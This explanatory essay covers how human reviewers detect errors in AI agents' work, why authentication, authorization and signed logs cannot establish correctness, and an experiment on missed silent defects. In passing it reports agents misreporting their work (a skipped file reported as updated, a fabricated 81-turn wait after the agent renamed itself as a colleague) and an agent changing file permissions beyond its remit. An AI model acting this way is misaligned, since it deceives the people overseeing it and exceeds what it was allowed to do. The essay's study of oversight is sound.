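# How human reviewers detect errors in AI agents' work, and why knowing which agent acted is not enough

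## What reviewers are asked to check, and what counts as an error

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to reach a goal a person has set. For a question about flights, a chatbot answers in text, while an agent can open the airline's site, compare fares and fill in the booking form. People use agents to write software, answer research questions, draft messages and handle paperwork, and someone usually has to approve their work. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept an agent's output or an action it proposes, and is often the person who asked for the work.

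Most current agents combine a large language model, a program trained to produce text, with ordinary software that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The harness puts the request into the model's input, and the model picks a tool. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the model picks again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the run hits a limit.

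The trace is the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and screenshots that the reviewer sees. In current systems, it can include an outline of the planned steps, a line of text for each action, summaries, links to sources and screenshots of the browser window, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The stated reasons call for some caution because they are also text generated by the model and can differ from what actually drove the action, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

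Suppose a company's accounts manager gives an agent a folder of 400 supplier invoices to reconcile. The agent has to match each one to an order and work out how much the company owes each supplier. One of the 400 documents is actually a credit note, which a supplier issues when it takes something off the bill, here 1,200 euros for goods that arrived damaged. The credit note has the same layout as the invoices and shows its amount without a minus sign, so the agent enters it as a charge. This adds 1,200 euros to the amount owed instead of subtracting them, making the total 2,400 euros too high. The totals still look tidy, and the work passes all the checks the manager supplied: every document appears exactly once, every document has a matching order number, and the lines add up to the grand total.

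### Plans, actions and results

A reviewer may have to judge a plan before work starts, a single action before it runs, or a finished result. *Permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, describes how Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, offers all three. In plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor.

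A plan shows whether the agent has the right goal, but not whether it will carry out the steps correctly. In the invoice job, the plan might be to open each document, match it to an order, and add up the amounts by supplier. This works for 399 of the documents, and the manager would have to think of credit notes unprompted to object to it.

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Magentic-UI, the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked with, asks before steps that a user cannot undo, such as paying for museum tickets. Some approvals matter much more than others. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* sorts actions by their stakes and by how easily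 someone could reverse them, and classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. In the invoice job, the agent would probably ask for permission to save a spreadsheet. Saving it is harmless, but a reviewer could not tell from the prompt that the spreadsheet contains a wrong figure.

These prompts are becoming less common in at least one widely used product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would review actions in place of the user unless the user chose otherwise. A second model blocks certain actions, including those that go beyond the request. Anthropic's documentation still warns users not to treat this mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. As automated checks take over the review of single actions, human review shifts to the plan and the result.

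Reviewing a finished result means opening the spreadsheet, reading the report, or going through the changed lines of code. The 17 experienced programmers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* talked about this work most. They also set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and could watch the agent as it ran, though they rarely did. In the invoice job, a reviewer can finally catch the mistake in the finished result because the spreadsheet row and the credit note now both exist and can be compared, but that row is one of 400 in the spreadsheet.

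### Why people review agents' work at all

A tester can check a conventional program against a list of the things it does, but an agent chooses its own steps, so the list has no natural end. If an agent chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, even if the files and websites it encounters stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues' core argument for human oversight is that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can write down every sequence or every failure in advance. Testing many steps also costs far more than testing single answers.

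Such a list would have to include errors that few people would think to put in a test plan, like those in a run that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

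The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Dhanorkar and colleagues object that rules of this sort assume people can do the job but don't spell out what it involves. Their objection also applies to the argument from testing. If testing before release leaves gaps, something has to examine the work during or after the run, but it doesn't follow that a person will see the mistake. Partnership on AI starts from similar premises but asks for automated monitors that halt the agent or call in a human. Mitchell and colleagues want people to stay involved, though they argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires.

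There is one thing that neither a test nor a monitor can supply by itself, which is knowledge of what the requester wanted.

### What makes an output wrong

An error is a mismatch between what the agent did or produced and what the requester needed, which may differ from what they asked for because instructions are nearly always incomplete. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a programmer explicitly tells an agent from what the programmer intends, and count a departure from either as a misalignment. In one of their cases, a programmer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. The wording of the request allowed both.

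Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, also look at how the agent carried out the job. In their view, an agent can deliver what the user asked for and still fail, for instance by rewriting a text when the user wanted only advice on it. They leave out tasks that the agent wasn't capable of doing, such as a coding problem it couldn't solve. A reviewer has to catch both kinds of failure.

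If need is the standard, the same output can be right for one person and wrong for another. Magentic-UI was asked to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and returned five of the six. The user noticed and called it "probably good enough". When asked about the cost of aquarium tickets, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which is fine for visitors and wrong for residents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people change their requirements after seeing part of the result. Some errors, though, are not a matter of taste. For example, the company does not owe the extra 2,400 euros on any reading of the accounts manager's request.

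Engineers who study reliability use "error" more narrowly. For them, a fault is the cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure is the system not delivering what it was supposed to. In the invoice job, the fault would be the decision to enter the credit note as a charge, the error would be the bad row, and the failure would be the inflated total that reaches the manager. A professional reviewer would call all three errors, and that broad sense is the useful one here. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns against treating errors and harms as interchangeable. In the invoice job, the company loses money only if somebody pays the bill.

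### Kinds of error

It helps to sort errors by where a reviewer has to look for them. A wrong fact or calculation is visible in the output itself. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses programming tasks with deliberate mistakes. In one task, the code is meant to merge overlapping class times, but a one-character mistake, visible on the screen, makes the code test whether the next class starts "at or before" the end of the current one, rather than "before" it. The code therefore merges a class that ends at ten with one that starts at ten.

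A missing requirement leaves nothing on the screen to look at, so the reviewer has to compare the output with the request to notice it, as with the sixth tuna recipe. Omissions seem to be common, at least in software. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined 154 attempts by an agent to fix reported problems in open-source projects. Hidden tests marked 101 of the fixes as defective, and the largest group of these lacked a branch of the logic, part of the implementation, or a check.

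An unstated assumption can also count as an error. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a database agent working on customer churn counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days as having left, although the organisation had its own definition. *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes such a guess, made without checking, from a hallucination, where the agent asserts an invented fact as known. The distinction is worth keeping because a guess may well turn out right, but the reviewer doesn't learn that there was a choice.

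A harmful side effect lies outside the output that the reviewer is checking. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, one agent was supposed to change the permissions on a set of files, except the user's own, but changed those too. Checking who the agent was (authentication) and what it was allowed to do (authorization) would not have prevented this if the agent was allowed to change permissions.

Finally, the agent's report may not match what it did. In one of the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, a user discovered that one of 15 files had never been updated, although the agent had reported otherwise. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in about 23% of 16,118 episodes of misalignment from real programming sessions, and that share grew between early 2025 and spring 2026 even as misalignment overall became rarer. Their method counts an episode only when the programmer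 pushed back in the conversation, so the figure excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

One mistake can fall into several categories. The credit note produces a wrong amount in the spreadsheet because the agent assumed, without saying so, that every document in the folder was a charge. If the agent's summary reads "400 invoices reconciled", the summary is also wrong.

### Silent defects and visible failures

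A visible failure is an error that produces an obvious sign, such as a failed test, an error message or an empty page. A silent defect triggers no warning and passes the checks provided. Dissanayake and colleagues prepared visible and silent versions of the same tasks, including one similar to the invoice job, in which a program has to add up a member's charges and refunds. In the visible version, the program returns nothing and fails the supplied checks, while in the silent version it ignores refunds but still passes. A reviewer could find the silent defect by reading the code, or by entering a charge with an equal refund and seeing whether the balance comes to zero.

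Whether a defect is silent depends on the checks as much as on the mistake. If the accounts manager had added a rule that flags any document with "credit" in its heading, the same mistake would have been a visible failure.

Some errors go unnoticed because of how the agent's code handles failures. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes programs that catch an internal error, discard it and carry on in a degraded state, so the output still looks successful. It argues that AI-written code consistently tends to do this, and that ordinary code review misses it because human programmers fail this way less often. If so, reviewers' experience with colleagues' mistakes would be an imperfect guide to an agent's.

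Letting a silent defect through is a form of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Two related terms come from research on earlier kinds of automation. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Automation complacency is paying less attention after a machine has worked reliably for a while. Writers use these terms loosely. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report applies "automation bias" to overreliance on AI in general. The accounts manager would show automation bias by trusting the agent's total over a supplier's statement that shows a lower one, and complacency by no longer opening the folder after ten clean months.

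## Why identity and permission do not establish correctness

Companies already check who is using their systems and what each user may do, and standards bodies are now adapting those checks to AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry, on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, how an organisation should identify its agents, limit what they can do and trace their actions back to a person's approval. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a conference session about it. These checks guard against dangers such as a stranger using a stolen key. The accounts manager has a different problem, a total that is 2,400 euros too high even though nobody has stolen anything.

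### What each check proves

Authentication confirms which agent, or which person behind it, is acting. The agent presents a credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common types and shows that they vary a lot in strength. The simplest is a fixed secret string, which works for anyone who holds it, so a service cannot distinguish the right agent from a thief with a copy. Better schemes make the agent show that it controls a cryptographic key, or confirm which software environment it runs in. That makes theft harder, but a successful check still only establishes who is making the request.

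Delegation means that a person gives an agent authority to act for them. In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want outside services to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person granted it the necessary permissions.

Authorization determines which actions an authenticated agent may take, and it can be broad or narrow. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000 each, but a particular order can still need its own authorization. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, explains that authorization may require authentication or delegation, but neither is enough to show that a specific request complies with the policy. A successful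 authorization check proves that the request satisfies the rules as written.

A signed log is a cryptographically sealed record of an agent's actions. Often each entry also contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines agent non-repudiation, the property that such a record should have. For every action of the kinds that matter, the record links the agent that acted, its inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. Nobody, including the agent's operator, can then deny or alter any of this without detection.

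A valid signature on a log does not show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example in which a signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account.

A verifiable execution record adds proof of how an output was produced. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, developed a method for confirming that an output came from an agent running its declared model and tools, even if the company hosting it is dishonest. They built a trading agent that attaches such a proof to each trade. The proof shows that the agent fetched its prices from the named service and that the named model produced the decision. It does not show that the trade was sensible, and the method assumes that outside services such as the price feed work as specified. More generally, as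 Basu (2026) points out in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a model can be proven to have run correctly and still produce a false statement.

The accounts manager's agent can pass all of these checks and still make an error. It logs in with its company-issued credential, and the manager delegated the reconciliation to it. Its permissions cover reading the folder and writing to the spreadsheet, and it does nothing else. A server outside the agent's control keeps a complete, signed log, which shows that the agent opened document 217 and then wrote 1,200 euros in the charges column. An execution record proves that the declared model produced this entry after reading that document. But document 217 is a credit note, so the amount should not have been entered as a charge.

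### The argument by premises

The case generalises, and it helps to set out why.

1. Identity is a property of the actor. It stays the same for everything the agent does under its credential.
2. Permission is a property of a class of actions. Permission to write to a spreadsheet covers every entry that the agent could make in it.
3. Correctness is a relation between one action, the facts and what the requester needs.

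The same agent can take a right action and a wrong one under the same permission. If the agent had correctly entered the credit note as a deduction, the entry would have had the same credential, the same permission and an equally valid signature. A check that looks only at those things must give the same result for both entries. Zhao argues similarly that if logs would be identical whether or not a claim is true, no sound rule that reads only those logs can settle the claim.

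The log has a charge in one case and a deduction in the other, but that difference is only useful to someone who also knows what kind of document number 217 is.

An action can be permitted and still be wrong, for more than one reason. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below the limit can still be wrong because it needed a manager's decision or the customer's consent, or because the company was not making refunds at the time. An action can also be wrong because the facts changed after the agent checked them. In *The Agent Has Been Verified. Now Prove the Execution*, an opinion piece for the building-controls trade, Butler imagines a ventilation agent that decides to save energy by bringing in less outdoor air. The agent is genuine and is permitted to adjust the dampers, but more people have entered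 the building since it took its readings. Both examples are invented, which is enough to show that such errors are possible but not how often they happen.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, separate two questions that people often confuse: whether an action would follow the rules, and whether it would do what the user wanted. A system can predict that a purchase will stay under budget and confirm afterwards that it did. Bhatia and Neuman think that nothing can confirm a match with intent in this way, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind and the outcome influences later feedback. Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026, cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions but is not presented as enforcing them.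 The engineering is sound, but Bhatia and Neuman criticise the name for overstating what the standard verifies.

Their view of intent is stronger than the argument needs. People often know, and can say, what they wanted. The accounts manager wanted the amount the company owes, and a supplier's statement would show whether the spreadsheet has the right amount. Checking the agent's identity and permissions never involves looking at that statement.

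Identity and permission can still be evidence of correctness, or make certain mistakes impossible. The replies to the argument rely mostly on this point.

### What a track record adds

Knowing which agent acted is useful if someone has recorded its past accuracy. Suppose agent A handles 98% of documents correctly and agent B 90%, and each processes 400. The reviewer should expect about 8 errors from A and 40 from B. A reviewer who has time to check only half of the 800 documents would come across 40 of the 48 expected errors by reading all of B's, compared with 24 by picking 400 at random.

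However, a reviewer who knows only which agent produced a row must assign the same 2% chance of error to every row of A's and the same 10% to every row of B's, so they cannot tell A's 8 wrong rows from the other 392. They can only accept or reject each agent's work as a whole. Rejecting all of B's work removes 40 wrong rows but also discards 360 right ones, while accepting all of A's lets 8 wrong rows through. If the reviewer spot-checks 50 of A's rows at random, there is about a one in three chance of missing all eight. One wrong row is enough to make a grand total wrong, as happened when the invoice agent got 399 of 400 documents right, a better rate than A's.

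A more detailed record would help more. Suppose the folder contains 8 credit notes, and A gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is again 98%, but a reviewer who knows about this weakness can go straight to the credit notes. The agent's identity then helps the reviewer find the errors, but only if the reviewer can also tell which documents are credit notes.

A's 98% accuracy is based only on errors that someone found, so any defects that reviewers missed were recorded as successes. If earlier reviewers had noticed only half of each agent's mistakes, A's recorded accuracy would be 99% and B's would be 95%. Bhatia and Neuman warn that acceptance rates and user feedback partly measure complacency.

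The record may not describe the agent running today, because a company can change the model, the instructions or the tools and keep the name. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments without any new code. They recommend that such changes require a new approval. Reviewers should also doubt accuracy figures measured before a change of this kind.

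A score from one company's agent can also mislead another company. Bhatia and Neuman discuss estimates of how well a single action matches the user's intent, which one company's agent might pass to another's. The receiving company gets the estimate without the conversation or reasoning behind it, and could get those only by seeing the first company's private logs. They conclude that a score without this context is worse than no score if the recipient simply believes it. An agent's long-run accuracy may not carry over between companies either. A rate of 98% on one firm's invoices may not hold for a firm whose suppliers lay out their credit notes differently.

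### What a label does to a reviewer's attention

Identity might also help by making people read more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested how 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations react when a label attributes code to an AI. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Humans had written all of the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed, but in two of the files a comment attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so the quality of the code cannot explain the difference in how they read it.

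People looked longer at the labelled code, though the label made hardly any difference for very short passages. It added about 5 seconds, or a third, on a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of the eye's jumps between resting points, taking short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming. The label had no clear effect on jump length. This measure may miss part of what matters, since someone who reads a passage twice has been more thorough but makes jumps of the same length.

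The experiment shows an effect on attention only. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped anyone find a mistake. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the participants said they had used it, some by going back and forth between the prompt and the code. The prompt, rather than the mention of AI, may therefore explain part of the extra looking.

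The interviews suggest that people draw different conclusions from the same label. Twenty participants said they had applied their usual criteria. The other twelve had changed theirs. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for problems of style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked for errors of logic. A reviewer who trusted AI more could easily spend longer on a faulty line and still be looking for the wrong kind of problem.

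*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) reports an older experiment that found the opposite effect on attention. Programmers looked less at code from Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than at code from a session with a human partner. Both results may well hold, because these programmers were writing programs with the assistant, not reviewing labelled files.

### What limits on an agent's permissions achieve

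Permissions limit the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it. South and colleagues compare two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user can give the agent their card details and ask it to keep to a budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. Or the booking service can store the card and enforce a spending limit itself. The agent may still book the wrong flight, but it can't spend more than the limit. The invoice agent has no permission to make payments, which leaves time for somebody to find its error.

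But a limit on each action does not limit how many actions go wrong. With a limit of $10,000 per order, a hundred bad orders can cost $1 million unless a separate rule caps the total. Surapani and colleagues count limits on the combined effect of many individually permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

Tight limits are also difficult to set. The usual principle, least privilege, is to give a program only the access its job requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. With looser limits, the agent can make more errors without exceeding its permissions.

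Strict permissions cause problems of their own. Bhatia and Neuman describe a hypothetical tenant whose agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification, which the tenant's agent may not share. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the tenant loses the deposit without getting the chance to negotiate. The example shows why stopping an agent isn't always the safe option.

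A cap does very little in the case of the credit note. An entry of 1,200 euros is ordinary for a supplier's bill, so any limit low enough to block it would also block much of the legitimate work.

### What signed records make possible later

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists auditability as a principle for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a task and afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by another.

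Such records are valuable once somebody suspects a problem. If a supplier queries the balance, the manager can use the log to find the row and the document behind it, then look for other credit notes that were handled the same way. Records also help establish what people did. In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation under an employee's name, but the server that issues permissions has no approval covering it. If the server's log is complete, that email refutes the firm's claim, although no record shows what the employee understood when confirming.

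How well a log exposes errors depends heavily on who keeps it. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. When the agent's own software kept the log, a chain of fingerprints over it flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving each action sign a receipt for it, so that the evidence comes from a party the agent does not control.

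Some records can expose errors in an agent's report of what it did. Basu's system signs a receipt for each tool call and compares it with the agent's report. If a search returned three emails and the agent mentions five, the system detects the mismatch immediately. In principle, a similar comparison could have caught the agent that reported updating 15 files when it had skipped one.

The receipt would not have caught the mistake with the credit note, because it would confirm only that the agent read the figure 1,200 in document 217, which it did. Basu explicitly excludes reasoning mistakes and cases where the tool itself returns bad data. The log therefore preserves the wrong entry, and someone still needs a reason to look at it.

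### How far a narrow permission can go

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) rejects the division between permission and correctness more directly. It calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem", and says the mechanism that enforces spending limits can also enforce quality gates.

Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission to send email specifies neither the recipient nor the content. The policy in Zhao's example is much narrower, since each approval must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. If the mail gateway checks both before delivery, the agent cannot send the file to a different address or substitute another file. Reviewers then don't need to watch for those mistakes, provided the approval itself was right. The permission still covers a class of actions, but that class can be narrow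 enough to exclude certain kinds of error.

The rule about "credit" in a document's heading could work the same way, by blocking the charge instead of only flagging the document. But somebody has to think of such a rule in advance, and software has to be able to apply it. Zhao gives "discloses no identifying information" as an example of a policy that depends on meaning and cannot be checked from the records alone. A quality gate is a correctness check built into the permission system, so it has the same limits as other automated checks.

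An even narrower permission could allow only one entry, a charge of 1,200 euros to this supplier for document 217. Authorization then guarantees that the agent makes exactly the entry the manager approved. But if the manager relied on the prompt when approving it, the agent has specific permission to make the mistake. To catch it, the manager would have to open document 217 and notice that it is a credit note.

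## The steps between an error and its detection

The accounts manager first has to decide that tidy totals and passed checks are not enough, and then look at something that bears on the mistake, such as the documents themselves. Opening document 217 and noticing that it is a credit note are separate steps. The manager then has to correct the row and the totals that depend on it. If the manager fails at any of these steps, the inflated total gets through.

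Dissanayake and colleagues traced this kind of sequence in an experiment. They planted mistakes in a coding agent's work and recorded what people did between receiving the faulty code and handing it in. The records show where each review stopped.

### The experiment

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old and could all write at least simple Python, a common programming language. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each completed six tasks, and each task called for one function that a gym's software might need, such as one that builds a waiting list for a class.

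Participants had a brief listing all the requirements, a code editor, a panel for running the code on their own inputs, and a chat with the agent, which wrote its changes directly into the file. They had to use the agent, and they could submit a function only after it passed a set of hidden checks. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

In each round of three tasks, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions, then completed a second round with new tasks. After every task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

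Two silent defects for each of 36 people makes 72 cases. One had no usable outcome, which leaves 71.

### Where the reviews stopped

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most of these followed the same path, and the table shows how many cases reached each step.

| Step | Cases | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code has a silent defect | 71 | – |
| The participant does some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
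| The checking is relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| It produces evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognises the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant corrects it | 26 | 87% |

In the other two resolved cases, the participant fixed the defect without a targeted check. According to the paper's text, both fixes came from inspecting and editing the code by hand, but according to a diagram's caption, one came from a generic check.

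Of the 43 missed defects, only six involved no extra checking. In 23 cases the participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for. In five, the participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, the participant had evidence that revealed the defect but did not recognise it, and in four the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. So about two-thirds of the misses happened before the participant had examined anything specific to the task.

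The weakest step is going from checking to running a relevant check, but the later losses also matter because they compound. If each of five steps succeeds 87% of the time, all five succeed only about half the time. If participants had managed the relevance step as reliably as the three after it, they would still have missed nearly half of the defects on this path. This estimate assumes that the extra people who reached the later steps would do as well on them as the others did. They might do worse, because people who think of a relevant check unprompted may also be better at reading its result.

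These counts depend on how the researchers classified messages and test inputs by hand, and two of them agreed on 75% of a sample. A participant who read the code silently and thought hard about refunds could leave little trace. A few cases could therefore move between generic and relevant checking, but probably not enough to remove the drop from 65 to 40.

### Why a check can miss the defect

Someone can check code and learn nothing about its defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds but correctly left out cancelled charges, so checking only cancelled charges would not reveal the error.

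Suppose a member has one approved charge of 50 euros. The function correctly returns 50. If the participant adds a cancelled charge of 30 euros, the function still correctly returns 50. If the participant instead adds a refund of 50 euros, the total should be zero, but the function still returns 50. Only the refund test exposes the defect. Someone who ran the cancellation test could reasonably feel they had been careful, since cancellations are part of the task.

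Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily help either. If an example gives the right answer once, it will do so every time, so repeating it adds no information about refunds.

Software testers have a general account of what a test needs to reveal a fault. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes Ammann and Offutt's version, which has four conditions. The test has to run the faulty part of the program, running it has to put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state has to carry through to the final result, and the tester has to look at the part of the result that is wrong. In the billing task, a test without any refunds fails the first condition. A test with a refund for one member fails the last if the participant reads only the total for another member.

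To design such a test, a person needs some idea of how the code might be wrong. Generic checks don't require this, so they are quick but weak. People also seem to favour tests they expect to pass. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, reports that testers tend to run more tests that confirm the expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure.

Some participants in the experiment left this thinking to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can help, since an agent might well include a refund in its tests, but a person who doesn't know what the tests cover can't tell what is still untested. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", tested that requirement and saw the code fail.

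Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed something similar among ten experienced developers who used a coding agent to add features to an unfamiliar web application. The five who were worse at explaining their work asked the agent to check itself in about 22% of their prompts, compared with 15% for the other five. With ten people, this difference could easily be chance. One developer passed 112 of 136 tests but scored zero for understanding and admitted to not really having looked at any files. Delegating the checks did no obvious harm here because the code mostly worked, but the developer would have had little to go on if the tests had missed something.

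Generic checking is also common outside the laboratory. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts in which researchers, mostly at American universities, described one occasion when they had used an AI tool for programming. About 53% mentioned running the code, while 3% mentioned a set of automated tests and 2% a colleague's review. In 31 of the 88 accounts about fixing a bug, running the code was the only check mentioned. The researchers may have done more than they wrote down, and most were using chatbots in 2025, not agents. A few described the kind of test that the billing task calls for. One made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out and ran the code on them.

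*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements, and 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

### Seeing the evidence without recognising it

In five of the 35 cases with revealing evidence, the participant did not realise what it meant. In the billing task, for example, a participant might enter a charge and an equal refund, see 50 on the screen and take it for the amount charged before refunds. The test has exposed the error, but the participant still has to know that the answer should be zero.

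Research on older kinds of automation suggests several reasons people miss an automated system's errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and was sometimes wrong. Their results suggest that people follow a wrong diagnosis because they don't fully check it against other information, because they see contradictory information and discount it, or because they look at that information without taking it in. In the last two cases, the person already has the contradictory evidence in front of them.

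Incomplete checking seems to be the more common problem in this line of research. In the earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and only a minority did so after checking everything they needed to. The silent defects show the same pattern, with far more misses before the evidence appeared than after. But *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early study of radiologists looking for lung nodules that attributed only about 30% of errors to failing to look at the nodule, and the rest to failures of recognition or decision. Unlike participants given the billing function, those radiologists knew in advance what kind of thing they were looking for.

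Correction is a separate step because participants had to hand in a function that worked. A participant could see that refunds were going wrong and still repair the code badly. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject the work needs only to recognize the error. By that standard, participants succeeded in 30 cases on the main path, and they fixed the code in 26.

### Which defects people found

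The average of 39% hides large differences between the six tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Merges back-to-back classes | Two classes that share a boundary | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Lists each member in only one class | A member who checks into two classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | Readings that arrive out of order | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
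| Waiting list | Keeps the first request in the file, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the file | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
| Class tags | Separates tags that differ only in capitals | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |

These rates are rough because each task had only about a dozen people, but the gap between one and nine out of 12 is hard to attribute to chance. It probably arises because the right test is more obvious from some briefs than from others. Refunds are one of only three kinds of entry in the billing task, so people would naturally try one, but nothing about a timetable draws attention to the exact minute when one class ends and another begins. The researchers had not seen such differences in their pilot.

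The 39% detection rate therefore depends on the choice of defects and shouldn't be read as the rate at which people catch agents' errors in general. With six defects like the one in the billing task, it might have been 75%, and with six like the one in the timetable, it might have been 8%. The setting also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have raised or lowered the rate. The functions were short and the brief listed every requirement, which made a relevant check much easier to think of than in a large codebase with a vague request. But nothing was at stake, and one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more. The findings on how people lose track of a defect probably apply to other settings better than the detection rate does.

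### Confidence

Participants who missed a silent defect were usually sure that their solution was right. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who had found and fixed the defect had good reason to be confident, but their average ratings were only slightly higher, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. In the timetable task, where 11 of 12 participants missed the defect, average confidence was 4.08.

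This makes sense given what most of them had done, because passing a generic check feels much like passing a relevant one. If the accounts manager confirms that all 400 documents appear exactly once, the work is real and the result is reassuring, but it has no bearing on the credit note.

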